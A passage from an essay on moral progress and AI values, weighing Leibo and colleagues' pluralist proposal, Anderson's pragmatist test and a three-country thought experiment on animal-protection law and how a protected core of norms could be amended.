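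Better forecasts would not fix a deeper problem with how the researchers measure progress. To avoid imposing their own moral views, they score it by closeness to later values, so a fifteenth-century AI would score well for anticipating the values of the people who ran the Atlantic slave trade. Qiu later led the 2025 study of the feedback loop between chatbots and their users, which examined the danger of lock-in but did not test this remedy.

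In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that moral change has a single end point that could be predicted. They reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics. Some disagreements seem to persist despite more education and information. For example, one culture may think it fair to divide things equally, while another thinks it fair to reward effort. Leibo and colleagues would help people live together despite their differences, as courts and legislatures already do, instead of looking for one set of human values.

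They propose four principles for AI. It should have enough information about its setting to behave appropriately there, and communities should be able to shape the norms it follows. It should also keep learning from approval and disapproval, and authority over it should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. A company could still supply one general model with basic safety limits, and communities would then adapt the model.

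The surveys behind moral argument theory don't settle who is right, because opinion in many countries can move in the same direction without converging. But an AI that learned from approval and disapproval would pick up a community's cruel rules along with its useful ones, because punishment can keep almost any norm in place. Leibo and colleagues themselves argue that people find it hard to tell important rules from "silly" ones, partly because they may punish violations of both in the same way.

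Leibo and colleagues deny that their approach is relativist. They accept that societies need some widely shared procedures and condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, and defend these as practical ways to protect coexistence rather than as timeless truths. So they too would give some norms special protection, though for a different reason than someone who believes in moral facts would.

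### A rule about animals

The treatment of animals is a good test of these arrangements, because people still disagree about it and both knowledge and technology keep changing. In 1822 Britain made it an offence to treat horses, cattle or sheep cruelly, but the act didn't protect dogs or hens. Parliament extended protection to dogs and banned cockfighting in 1835, and in 2022 it recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient.

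Suppose three countries start with the rule of 1822. The first freezes it, and the second lets any majority change it. The third puts in its core the general principle that nobody may make an animal suffer seriously without good reason, and leaves the details to ordinary law. In the third country, changing the core takes two majority votes ten years apart. Permission for any practice that causes serious suffering lapses after ten years unless parliament reviews the evidence and renews it. Regions may adopt stricter rules.

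| Event | Frozen rule | No protection | Protected core, open details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority wants to protect dogs | No change | Dogs gain protection | Dogs gain protection |
| Farmers start to keep hens in small cages | The rule doesn't apply | A majority can ban or ignore it | Parliament must review the practice every ten years |
| A food shortage turns voters against all protection | The rule survives | The rule disappears | The core survives unless voters still agree ten years later |
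| Most people come to think that taste is no reason to kill animals | No change | A majority can ban it | A majority can ban it |

To estimate how well the third country's delay works, suppose parliament could vote on the core once a decade, and each time there is a 10 per cent chance that a panic has produced a majority for repeal. If one vote is enough to repeal the core, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving a century without interruption. If repeal takes two successive votes, the chance is about 92 per cent. That chance falls to about 64 per cent if each panic has an even chance of lasting until the next vote. A lasting majority can still change the core, but has to wait ten years.

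The mixed arrangement has a serious weakness, because "good reason" can mean almost anything. If most people think cheap eggs are a good reason to keep hens in cages, parliament can renew its permission every ten years without breaking the rule. A more exact core, such as a ban on cages below a certain size, would be harder to evade, but might become irrelevant when farming methods changed.

Animals also can't protest, vote or report on how an experiment has gone for them. They largely can't use Anderson's remedy, which is to let those affected challenge the powerful, so somebody has to speak for them. Animal Charity Evaluators compares animal advocates with the British abolitionists, who tried to make people care about victims most of them had never met. If Tam is right that enslaved people played little direct part in the British campaign, its success gives animal advocates some hope. But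 advocates may misunderstand those they speak for, as many white abolitionists did, and animals can't correct them in words.

### Who judges, and who may change the core

People need a standard to call a change an improvement, but they often disagree about standards for the same reasons they disagree about the change. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests looking at how the change came about. If people reached a new norm by correcting a bias or learning from an experiment in living, we have some reason to think it is better. We can then assess a change without first assuming that our own values are right.

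This test gives sensible results in the animal example. A parliament that protects octopuses after studies of how they respond to injury has learned something about octopuses. A food shortage might justify killing more animals for a while, but it gives voters no evidence that animal suffering doesn't matter, so it doesn't justify abandoning all protection.

But people who disagree about morals may also disagree about what counts as learning. Leibo and colleagues point out that some communities defer to experiments and others to elders or sacred texts. The test can also reject good changes. On Tam's account, British abolition owed more to national honour than to moral discovery, and few of the people it most affected took part. It would be safer to use the test to decide how much further scrutiny a change needs than to block every reform that fails it. Changes made in a panic or without hearing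 those affected would get early reviews.

Someone also has to be able to change the core. It gives no protection if any current majority can change it, and it is frozen if nobody can. A council of guardians could become the kind of central power that Hanson fears. Anthropic and OpenAI currently decide for themselves when to revise the documents that guide their models. That may be acceptable while people can switch to other models, but it would not be if one system enforced the law. Dividing the power is probably safest. A minority could have the right to propose a change, successive majorities could decide on it, and a separate court could interpret the result. The rule for amending the core also has to be as hard to change as the core itself, or a majority could weaken the rule and then change the core.

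Even a good amendment rule may fail, and people have sometimes bypassed one. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if every state agreed. The drafters of the present Constitution ignored this and declared that it would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had approved it. An AI that enforced the Articles perfectly would have had to stop them. The German Basic Law handles this better because its last article lets the German people replace it with a constitution they freely adopt. People who had an AI enforce a constitution would need a similar article, and would have to specify in advance how the AI could tell a free decision by the people from a seizure of power.
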